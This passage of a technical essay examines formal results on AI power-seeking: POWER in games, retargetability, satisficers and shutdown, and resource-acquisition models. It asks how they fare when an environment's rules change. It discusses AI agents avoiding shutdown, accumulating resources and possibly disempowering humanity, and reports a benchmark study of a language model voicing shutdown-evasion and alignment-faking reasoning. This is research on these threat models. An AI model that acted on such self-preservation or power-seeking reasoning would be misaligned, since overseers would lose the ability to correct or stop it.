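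That no longer works if the porter is also an optimiser whose best policy depends on the agent's. Neither has a transition function until the other's policy is fixed. The published extensions of POWER avoid this problem by holding someone's policy fixed.

### POWER in games

Jacob Stavrianos and Turner proposed an extension to games in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), which they posted as midco and TurnTrout. They use Bayesian games, in which chance gives each player a type, such as a goal, and the players then choose their actions independently. A strategy says what a player does for each type. To find player i's POWER, one freezes everyone else's strategies, finds the best expected reward that i could get for each of its types, and takes the average:

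POWER(i, σ) = average over i's types of [the best expected reward i can get when the others follow σ].

Here σ is the full list of the players' strategies. The definition lets player i change its own strategy while the other players keep theirs.

Stavrianos and Turner prove a result for constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. The players' POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c only when σ is a Nash equilibrium, meaning each player's strategy is already a best response to the others'. This follows because each player's best response earns at least as much as its current strategy, and the players' current earnings sum to c.

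Matching pennies illustrates the theorem. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 if the coins match, and the other wins 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, each could be sure of winning against the other's strategy, so their POWERs add up to 2. If both choose at random, neither can win more than half the time, and the total falls to 1.

The players' total POWER is highest when they leave each other the most mistakes to exploit. Stavrianos and Turner use "power-scarcity" for the general idea that gaining POWER in a multi-agent game tends to come at another player's expense, increasingly so as the players get better. The theorem supports this only for constant-sum games, where the players' interests are opposed by assumption. It doesn't show that agents with unrelated goals end up in such a game.

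They also suspect that when all players have identical rewards, total POWER equals the sum of what each could get if everyone cooperated perfectly. The conjecture needs some assumption about coordination. Suppose two players each earn 1 if both go left, 1/2 if both go right, and 0 if they choose differently. Both going right is a Nash equilibrium, yet each player's POWER there is only 1/2, because neither can make the other switch to left.

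In these games, all players choose once, at the same time. Stavrianos and Turner planned to extend the analysis to games with a sequence of decisions. Studying rules that change as agents learn would require such games.

### Two agents in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence*, Edouard Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) measured POWER for two agents moving at the same time through a small maze. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI. Harris and simonsdsuo assumed that the AI learns so much faster than the human that the human appears not to learn at all.

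The human agent learns first, finding the best policy for each of many randomly drawn reward functions while the AI agent moves at random. The experimenters then freeze the human's policy so that it can't adapt, draw a reward function for the AI, and let the AI find its best response. The AI's POWER is the average value of these best responses. The human's POWER is the average value of its frozen policy when the AI plays these best responses. Both averages use the same subtraction and rescaling as ordinary POWER.

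The maze has 31 cells, so there are 961 combinations of positions for the two agents. Each agent's reward for each combination is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, so the two agents' rewards are unrelated. Harris and simonsdsuo calculated both agents' POWER in each combination and correlated the two sets of values. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. They then repeated the experiment with a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell, which leaves 930 combinations.

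| Discount rate | Correlation when agents can share a cell | Correlation when they can't |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, which Harris and simonsdsuo call "instrumental misalignment-by-default". When the agents can share a cell and γ is 0.1, the human's POWER in one position is 0.680 with the AI next to it in a corridor, but falls to 0.653 with the AI at a junction, where the AI has more moves.

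The ban on sharing a cell reverses this order, to 0.640 and 0.651, because the AI in the corridor now blocks one of the human's moves. Two short-sighted agents each have less POWER when they are next to each other, so they share an interest in keeping apart, which makes the correlation less negative.

For far-sighted agents, the same ban makes it more negative. The AI has its highest POWER when the human is in a dead-end corridor and the AI is close enough to block the exit, and the human's POWER is much lower there. The advantage appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9. Harris notes that the AI prefers keeping its own options open to blocking the corridor, since it would have to stand at the entrance to do so. It values being able to block the exit. This resembles an agent that wants to control the doors before it knows which room it will prefer.

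### Unrelated goals, or an unpredictable neighbour?

Some of the negative correlation may come from the order of learning rather than from competition over options. In these experiments, each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so each move by the AI changes the value of the human's moves.

In one example, a human agent looks one step ahead and has two moves. If the AI has only one possible move, the human picks the better of two known rewards and gets 2/3 on average. If the AI has two possible moves, each of the human's moves can lead to either of two rewards. The AI chooses between them by its own unrelated goal, so to the human they are equally likely. The human does best by picking the move with the higher average reward, which gives it 37/60 on average, or about 0.62. The AI loses nothing, because it knows the human's frozen policy. The extra move therefore raises the AI's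 POWER and lowers the human's, though the AI gains nothing from the human's loss.

If the human could relearn against the AI's new policy, the human would know which move was coming and get 2/3 again. This seems a plausible explanation for much of the short-sighted result when agents can share a cell, and it fits the finding that the AI's POWER there barely depends on where the human is. It doesn't explain away the corridor result, where the AI can physically restrict the human's movements.

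Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. They report only a few of the hundreds of experiments they ran. Early tests suggested that the AI's behavior while the human is learning matters a good deal. They used independent uniform rewards throughout and point out that real rewards are sparser. Gladstone AI, where Harris worked, has released the code as POWERplay so that others can vary these choices.

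The experiments are also limited in a more basic way as evidence about changing rules, because they cover a single shift but don't cover two agents that keep adapting to each other. The human learns in one stationary world and then has to act in another, while the AI only ever faces a human who doesn't change.

### When fewer options are better

An extra option can never lower the best value an agent can achieve when its opponent's behavior is fixed, because the agent can ignore the option, but it can lower that value when the opponent reacts. A commenter on Harris's first post in the series gives the example of a used car that could sell for anything between $5,000 and $10,000. A buyer who makes a binding public commitment to pay no more than $5,000 gives up options but gets a better deal, because the seller's best response is to accept.

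Harris replies that the value of such sacrifices depends on the context. One can model the buyer's commitment by recording it in the state and having the seller respond by a fixed rule. Suppose the seller would accept $5,000 if the buyer commits, but would otherwise insist on $7,500. Either way, the buyer has two possible outcomes, a sale at a single price or no sale. Swapping the two sale prices turns one set of outcomes into the other, so every orbit is tied. The orbit count gives no reason to commit, because it includes as many goals that prefer paying $7,500 as goals that prefer paying $5,000. A real buyer commits because they have a particular goal, which is to spend less money.

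## Do more general theorems avoid the assumption of fixed rules?

Several more general theorems don't assume fixed rules, but the conditions they rely on can still fail when the rules change. The broadest theorem covers agents that are far from optimal, as long as giving them a different goal would redirect their behavior. The worked examples below, and the extensions of published results to changing rules, come from short derivations, not from published sources.

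### Decisions that a new goal can redirect

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* defines precisely when a parameter θ, such as a reward function, can redirect a decision procedure. For two sets of outcomes A and B, let f(A | θ) be the chance that the procedure produces an outcome in A, and f(B | θ) the chance that it produces one in B. The procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if one permutation φ satisfies the following for every allowed θ:

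f(A | θ) > f(B | θ) implies f(A | φθ) < f(B | φθ).

Every orbit then has at least as many parameters favouring B as favouring A. There is also a version for multiple copies. A procedure is n-fold retargetable if, for each orbit, one can find n permutations that meet three conditions:

- Each permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B.
- The resulting parameters are still among the allowed ones.
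- Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

**Theorem 3.6.** If a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters favouring B as favouring A.

The proof is the same count as for observation histories, and the third condition ensures that it counts no member twice.

These conditions do not involve an MDP. The environment matters only through f, since the outcome of a decision depends on the rules in force while the agent acts, and those rules may follow any schedule. One must instead prove that relabelling the parameters redirects the outcome under that schedule.

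The result also depends on which outcomes one counts. In an example from Turner and Tadepalli, an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. A procedure that picks the first action with the highest reward is four-fold retargetable away from climbing down, so it tends to pick a fatal action. Most goals about later outcomes, however, favour climbing down. The count over first actions ignores what the actions lead to, so it holds whatever the rules are but can't be used to predict whether the agent will survive.

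### A satisficer at the canal lock

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option that is good enough. In Turner and Tadepalli's version, it chooses with equal probability among the available options whose expected utility reaches a threshold.

Suppose a satisficer starts at the entry of the earlier lock world on date 0, and can also switch itself off. If it enters the chamber on date 0, the rules for date 1 let it move to any of three permanent rooms. The satisficer knows the schedule and cares only about where it ends up. Off and the three rooms all have different utilities. Swapping Off with any room leaves the set of four places unchanged, so Theorem 3.6 applies with n = 3. The table groups the 24 ways of assigning the utilities by how many places reach the threshold.

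| Places that are good enough | Assignments favouring the rooms | Assignments favouring Off | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 1 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

A less demanding satisficer is therefore no more likely to switch off. When every place is good enough, it picks one of the four at random and ends up in a room three times out of four, whatever its goal.

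Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same tendency holds for any procedure that chooses based only on the expected utilities of its options, including one that always picks the worst option. Their proof requires that B contain n copies of A and that each swap leave the agent's full set of options unchanged.

The alternating world, where living agents must keep moving and switched-off agents stay put, doesn't meet this requirement for date-blind goals. Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 0.98 chooses between this world's long-run patterns. If the four states have rewards 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0 in some order, living averages at most 0.975 per step and never reaches the threshold. Off reaches it in six of the 24 assignments, so the satisficer favours Off in those six and living in none. But if one state has reward 2 and the others 0, the same satisficer favours living in three of the four possible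 assignments and Off in the other. So neither living nor Off is favoured for most date-blind goals.

### When the rules change after training

Theorem 3.6 can also describe a whole training process, with θ as the reward function used in training and f as the chance that the trained agent ends up in A or B. The theorem then allows the rules to change between training and use.

Suppose a learner tries each of four levers once, in separate training runs. It records the reward from each and afterwards always presses the lever with the highest recorded reward. In training, lever 1 leads to Off, and levers 2, 3 and 4 lead to rooms 1, 2 and 3.

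Suppose that after training every lever's destination shifts by one. Lever 1 now leads to room 1, lever 2 to room 2, lever 3 to room 3 and lever 4 to Off. The learner never gets what it learned to pursue. If room 3 had the highest reward, it switches itself off, and if Off had the highest reward, it goes to room 1. Yet of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards, 18 still end in a room and six in Off, the same split as if the levers had not changed. Giving the highest reward to a different place still changes where the learner ends up, so it remains three-fold retargetable. It seems a stretch to say that this learner seeks power, because it ends up in the larger set of outcomes by mistake.

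Suppose instead that the corridor to the rooms is blocked during training and opens afterwards. Levers 2, 3 and 4 then give no reward during training, while lever 1 gives the reward for Off. If all rewards are positive, the learner settles on lever 1 for all 24 assignments and keeps pressing it after the corridor opens. This change affected only the rooms, whereas the first change affected all four places in the same way. If lever 1 had been disconnected during training instead, the learner would have stayed on for every assignment.

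Turner and Tadepalli describe a real case like the blocked corridor. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so none of the rewards they consider can train it to go elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm built for exploration, is probably much easier to redirect. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so produce stronger tendencies to seek power. If they are right, better methods should also recover from some changes in the rules. For example, a learner that kept exploring after training would discover the open corridor.

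They also conjecture that if a sequence of decision procedures converges to one with such a tendency, the procedures will show the tendency after a finite time, under "rather mild conditions". A version for rules that gradually settle would be useful, but the conditions would have to exclude ties. If the final procedure chooses A and B equally often for every goal, it meets the definition of the tendency, yet every earlier procedure might choose A slightly more often and so fail to meet it.

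### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar ask whether an agent will avoid shutdown in a new situation, counting only goals consistent with its training rewards. Thorstad lists their result among those that build on the Markov model of Turner and colleagues. The transition function in that model doesn't depend on time, so the agent faces a new situation under unchanged rules.

The second condition for n-fold retargetability suits this smaller set of goals. It permits a reassignment of rewards only if it agrees with what the agent saw in training. Suppose neither Off nor any of n living states appeared in training, and the agent can reach and hold each of those states under the actual schedule. The condition then permits swapping Off's reward with that of any of these states. By the earlier shutdown test, shutdown is strictly best for at most 1/(n + 1) of the permitted reassignments.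 With four such states, the bound is 1/5. If the rules later make two of them impossible to hold, it rises to 1/3.

Training that included shutdowns would make a bigger difference, because it would fix the reward of Off and rule out the swaps. Suppose the agent has learned that Off is worth 0.9, the rewards of the unseen states are independent and uniform, and the agent has nowhere else to settle. If it cares only about the long run, it prefers Off to all four unseen states with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If it can settle in only two of them, the probability is 0.81. Staying on would be more likely than shutting down only if the agent could settle in at least seven unseen states.

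### Evidence from a trained language model

Turner no longer thinks that the results about optimal policies matter much in practice. In a note dated 16 May 2023 at the top of his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he calls the post "practically irrelevant to alignment", the same verdict he gives his history result. He also calls its picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning "cripplingly unrealistic".

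The note describes the retargetability paper's treatment as more realistic. That paper doesn't assume that trained agents maximise reward, but its prediction for advanced systems relies on the idea that different rewards would train different internal goals. Turner and Tadepalli present this idea as speculation, so whether training makes a system more inclined to preserve itself or gather resources is partly an empirical question.

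Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through three stages of its later training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first trained the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained it on comparisons between answers. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trained it on problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, with an automatic checker marking its answers.

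They tested 16 saved versions of the model on the same 76 tasks from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. The tasks cover behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-replicating, hiding unwanted behaviour and pretending to be aligned. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for such reasoning, and responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

| Version | Instrumental responses | 95% confidence interval |
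|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| RLVR, step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final release | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate rose early in training and then fell below its starting level. Between SFT and the final release, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental responses and three started. Paired tests support the overall fall, with p-values of 0.03 or less, although the abstract and the main text give slightly different figures. In preliminary results for a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the rate fell from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end.

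Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the tasks explained the pattern. Framing effects, such as overtly harmful language, accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores, and removing a linear framing effect did not change the fall. The choice of judge is a bigger concern, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of responses on average but only 55% at the peak. The direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates. The study also capped response length, which might have cut off some versions' reasoning before it reached a conclusion.

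These results count against the prediction that more reinforcement learning makes a model steadily more likely to express instrumental reasoning. They don't test the retargetability theorem, which compares many reward functions, because the study covered only one training recipe. They also don't show what the model would do in an environment where it could act over time, whether or not the rules changed.

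### Resources that come and go

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) takes a different approach that does not count goals. It divides the universe into regions, each with its own state and transition function. At every step, the agent allocates resources to regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent decides when to stop, and its utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states.

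The agent's resources, and with them its available actions, can therefore vary over time. But the transition functions are fixed, so the same action in the same region, with the same state and resources, always has the same effect.

The main result concerns a region the agent is indifferent to. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for that region that returns at least the resources it uses at every step and produces something new at some point. Let u be the highest score the agent could achieve in all the other regions without outside resources. If a cheap lunch would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that scores more than u, every optimal strategy extracts new resources from the region. The same conclusion holds when the agent cares about the region, provided that the region's possible final states differ in value by at most Δ and the plan elsewhere scores more than u + Δ.

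The proof still works if each transition function depends on the date, because it combines the cheap lunch with the plan for the other regions without moving any action to a different date. One only has to use the actual schedule when calculating u and checking that both plans are possible.

The result is so robust because the definition of a cheap lunch is strict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which use energy at first and return it later, but their formal definition excludes any plan that has used more resources than it has returned, even for one step. Changing rules matter most for such investments. If a panel uses three units of energy at first and returns one on each later date, it produces a net gain from the fourth of those dates. If the sunlight stops after the second, the agent has lost a unit.

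Their main example also depends on fixed rules in a way the theorem doesn't. In their "Bit Universe", each region is a row of m bits. At each step, the agent can burn one bit per region, which permanently destroys the bit and releases a unit of energy. It can spend energy to change a 0 elsewhere into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with at least m zeros in total, an optimal agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in any region it is indifferent to. The proof relies on the agent being able to add another move at the end. If burning becomes impossible after ten steps, the agent can burn at most ten bits in that region, so at least 90 bits of a 100-bit region survive.

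Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that a powerful agent wouldn't leave people alone merely because it didn't care about them. When the rules change, this argument holds only if the resources are available early enough to be useful and the region where people live offers a net gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a net gain is likely because the Earth has so much accessible energy.

### Power in decision trees

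The decision trees that Tarsney uses allow rules that depend on the date, and their chance events can represent random changes. His results therefore apply directly to any change in the rules within a finite tree.

He defines an agent's power by the set of lotteries over final outcomes that it can bring about. He considers a "random agent" whose utility function comes from a probability distribution that makes every reassignment of utilities among the outcomes equally likely, rules out no range of utility functions, and gives complete indifference probability zero. If one branch offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the first. If the first branch instead offers relabelled versions of the second's lotteries, the agent is at least as likely to choose the first as the second, which is close to the result of the pairing argument.

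Some branches can't be ranked at all. With four possible outcomes, Tarsney's proof compares the following two branches:

- In the first, the agent eliminates one outcome, and each of the other three has a chance of 1/3.
- In the second, the agent raises one outcome's chance to 1/2, and each of the other three has a chance of 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please, with utility 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, gets 1 from the first branch and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. His assumptions about random goals allow both kinds of agent, so no ranking of the branches by power can be used to predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

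Changing rules don't weaken this result, but they can produce more pairs of this kind. One example is the earlier choice between three rooms with unreliable doors and two rooms certain to be open. If all the doors had been reliable, the three rooms would have contained a copy of the two.

Tarsney also argues that free information never reduces an agent's power, because the agent can always ignore it. When the rules change, information that takes time to gather isn't free in this sense. An agent that spends a time step learning what is behind a door may find that the door has closed.

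Dmitri Gallow's paper "Instrumental Divergence" is more sceptical. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't count power among them. Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make it useful by definition. As Thorstad reports the argument, highly capable agents may tend to keep their options open, but disempowering people might close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Agents that tend to preserve options also need not tend to maximize the chance that those options last.

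That last distinction matters more when the rules can change. An agent that wants to keep its options has no reason to secure an open door if nothing threatens it, but often has one if doors may jam. In the earlier example of wedging doors open, though, a modest penalty outweighed that reason for most randomly drawn goals. This doesn't answer Gallow's point about people, since disempowering them may still close more options than it protects.

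### Is this kind of convergence strong enough?

Thorstad argues that none of this is enough to support the fear that AI will disempower humanity. He separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals.
- Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

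The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, while the usual formal results are about the first. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Thorstad also objects that the result about shutdown belongs at a different stage of the argument. A tendency to avoid shutdown helps explain why people might fail to stop an agent that is already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the agent would try. The conjecture by Turner and colleagues about accumulating resources would connect the two, but Thorstad finds little argument for it.

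The best available reply is Tarsney's, which answers an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism. He shows that agents may make real sacrifices and take real risks to gain power. Suppose an agent can either get a utility of 0.5 for certain or try for a powerful position worth 0.9 and get 0 if it fails. It should try if the chance of failure is below 4/9. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be reason enough to worry.

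This answers the objection that the theorems are only about what would be useful, but it doesn't address Thorstad's main point. If the agent in the example also valued people's freedom, and counted violating it to gain power as a loss of 0.5, power would be worth 0.4 and the agent would decline to seek it even if success were certain. Tarsney acknowledges that he hasn't shown that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. For example, if everyone sharing a pizza would accept whatever anyone else suggested, each of them has complete power over the toppings.

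The dispute therefore depends on which goals training produces. Thorstad expects language models to understand moral limits well enough to avoid the worst mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons. One refusal is weak evidence about what an agent would do. The OLMo-3 results aren't evidence about actions, but they show that a model's expressed reasoning about shutdown and deception can change substantially during training. Krakovna and Kramar's approach seems the most useful response to Thorstad because it replaces random goals with goals consistent with training.

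Changing rules strengthen his case against the theorems, since the symmetries they need are harder to find and a count based on today's rules can give the wrong answer. They don't affect his main objection, which would apply equally if the rules never changed. They also weaken his argument about Dreamland, which is a safe place to send an agent only if the agent can never leave. If a later change in the rules gave the agent a steady chance of returning to the start, entering Dreamland would be no more final than the shutdown that ends in a restart.
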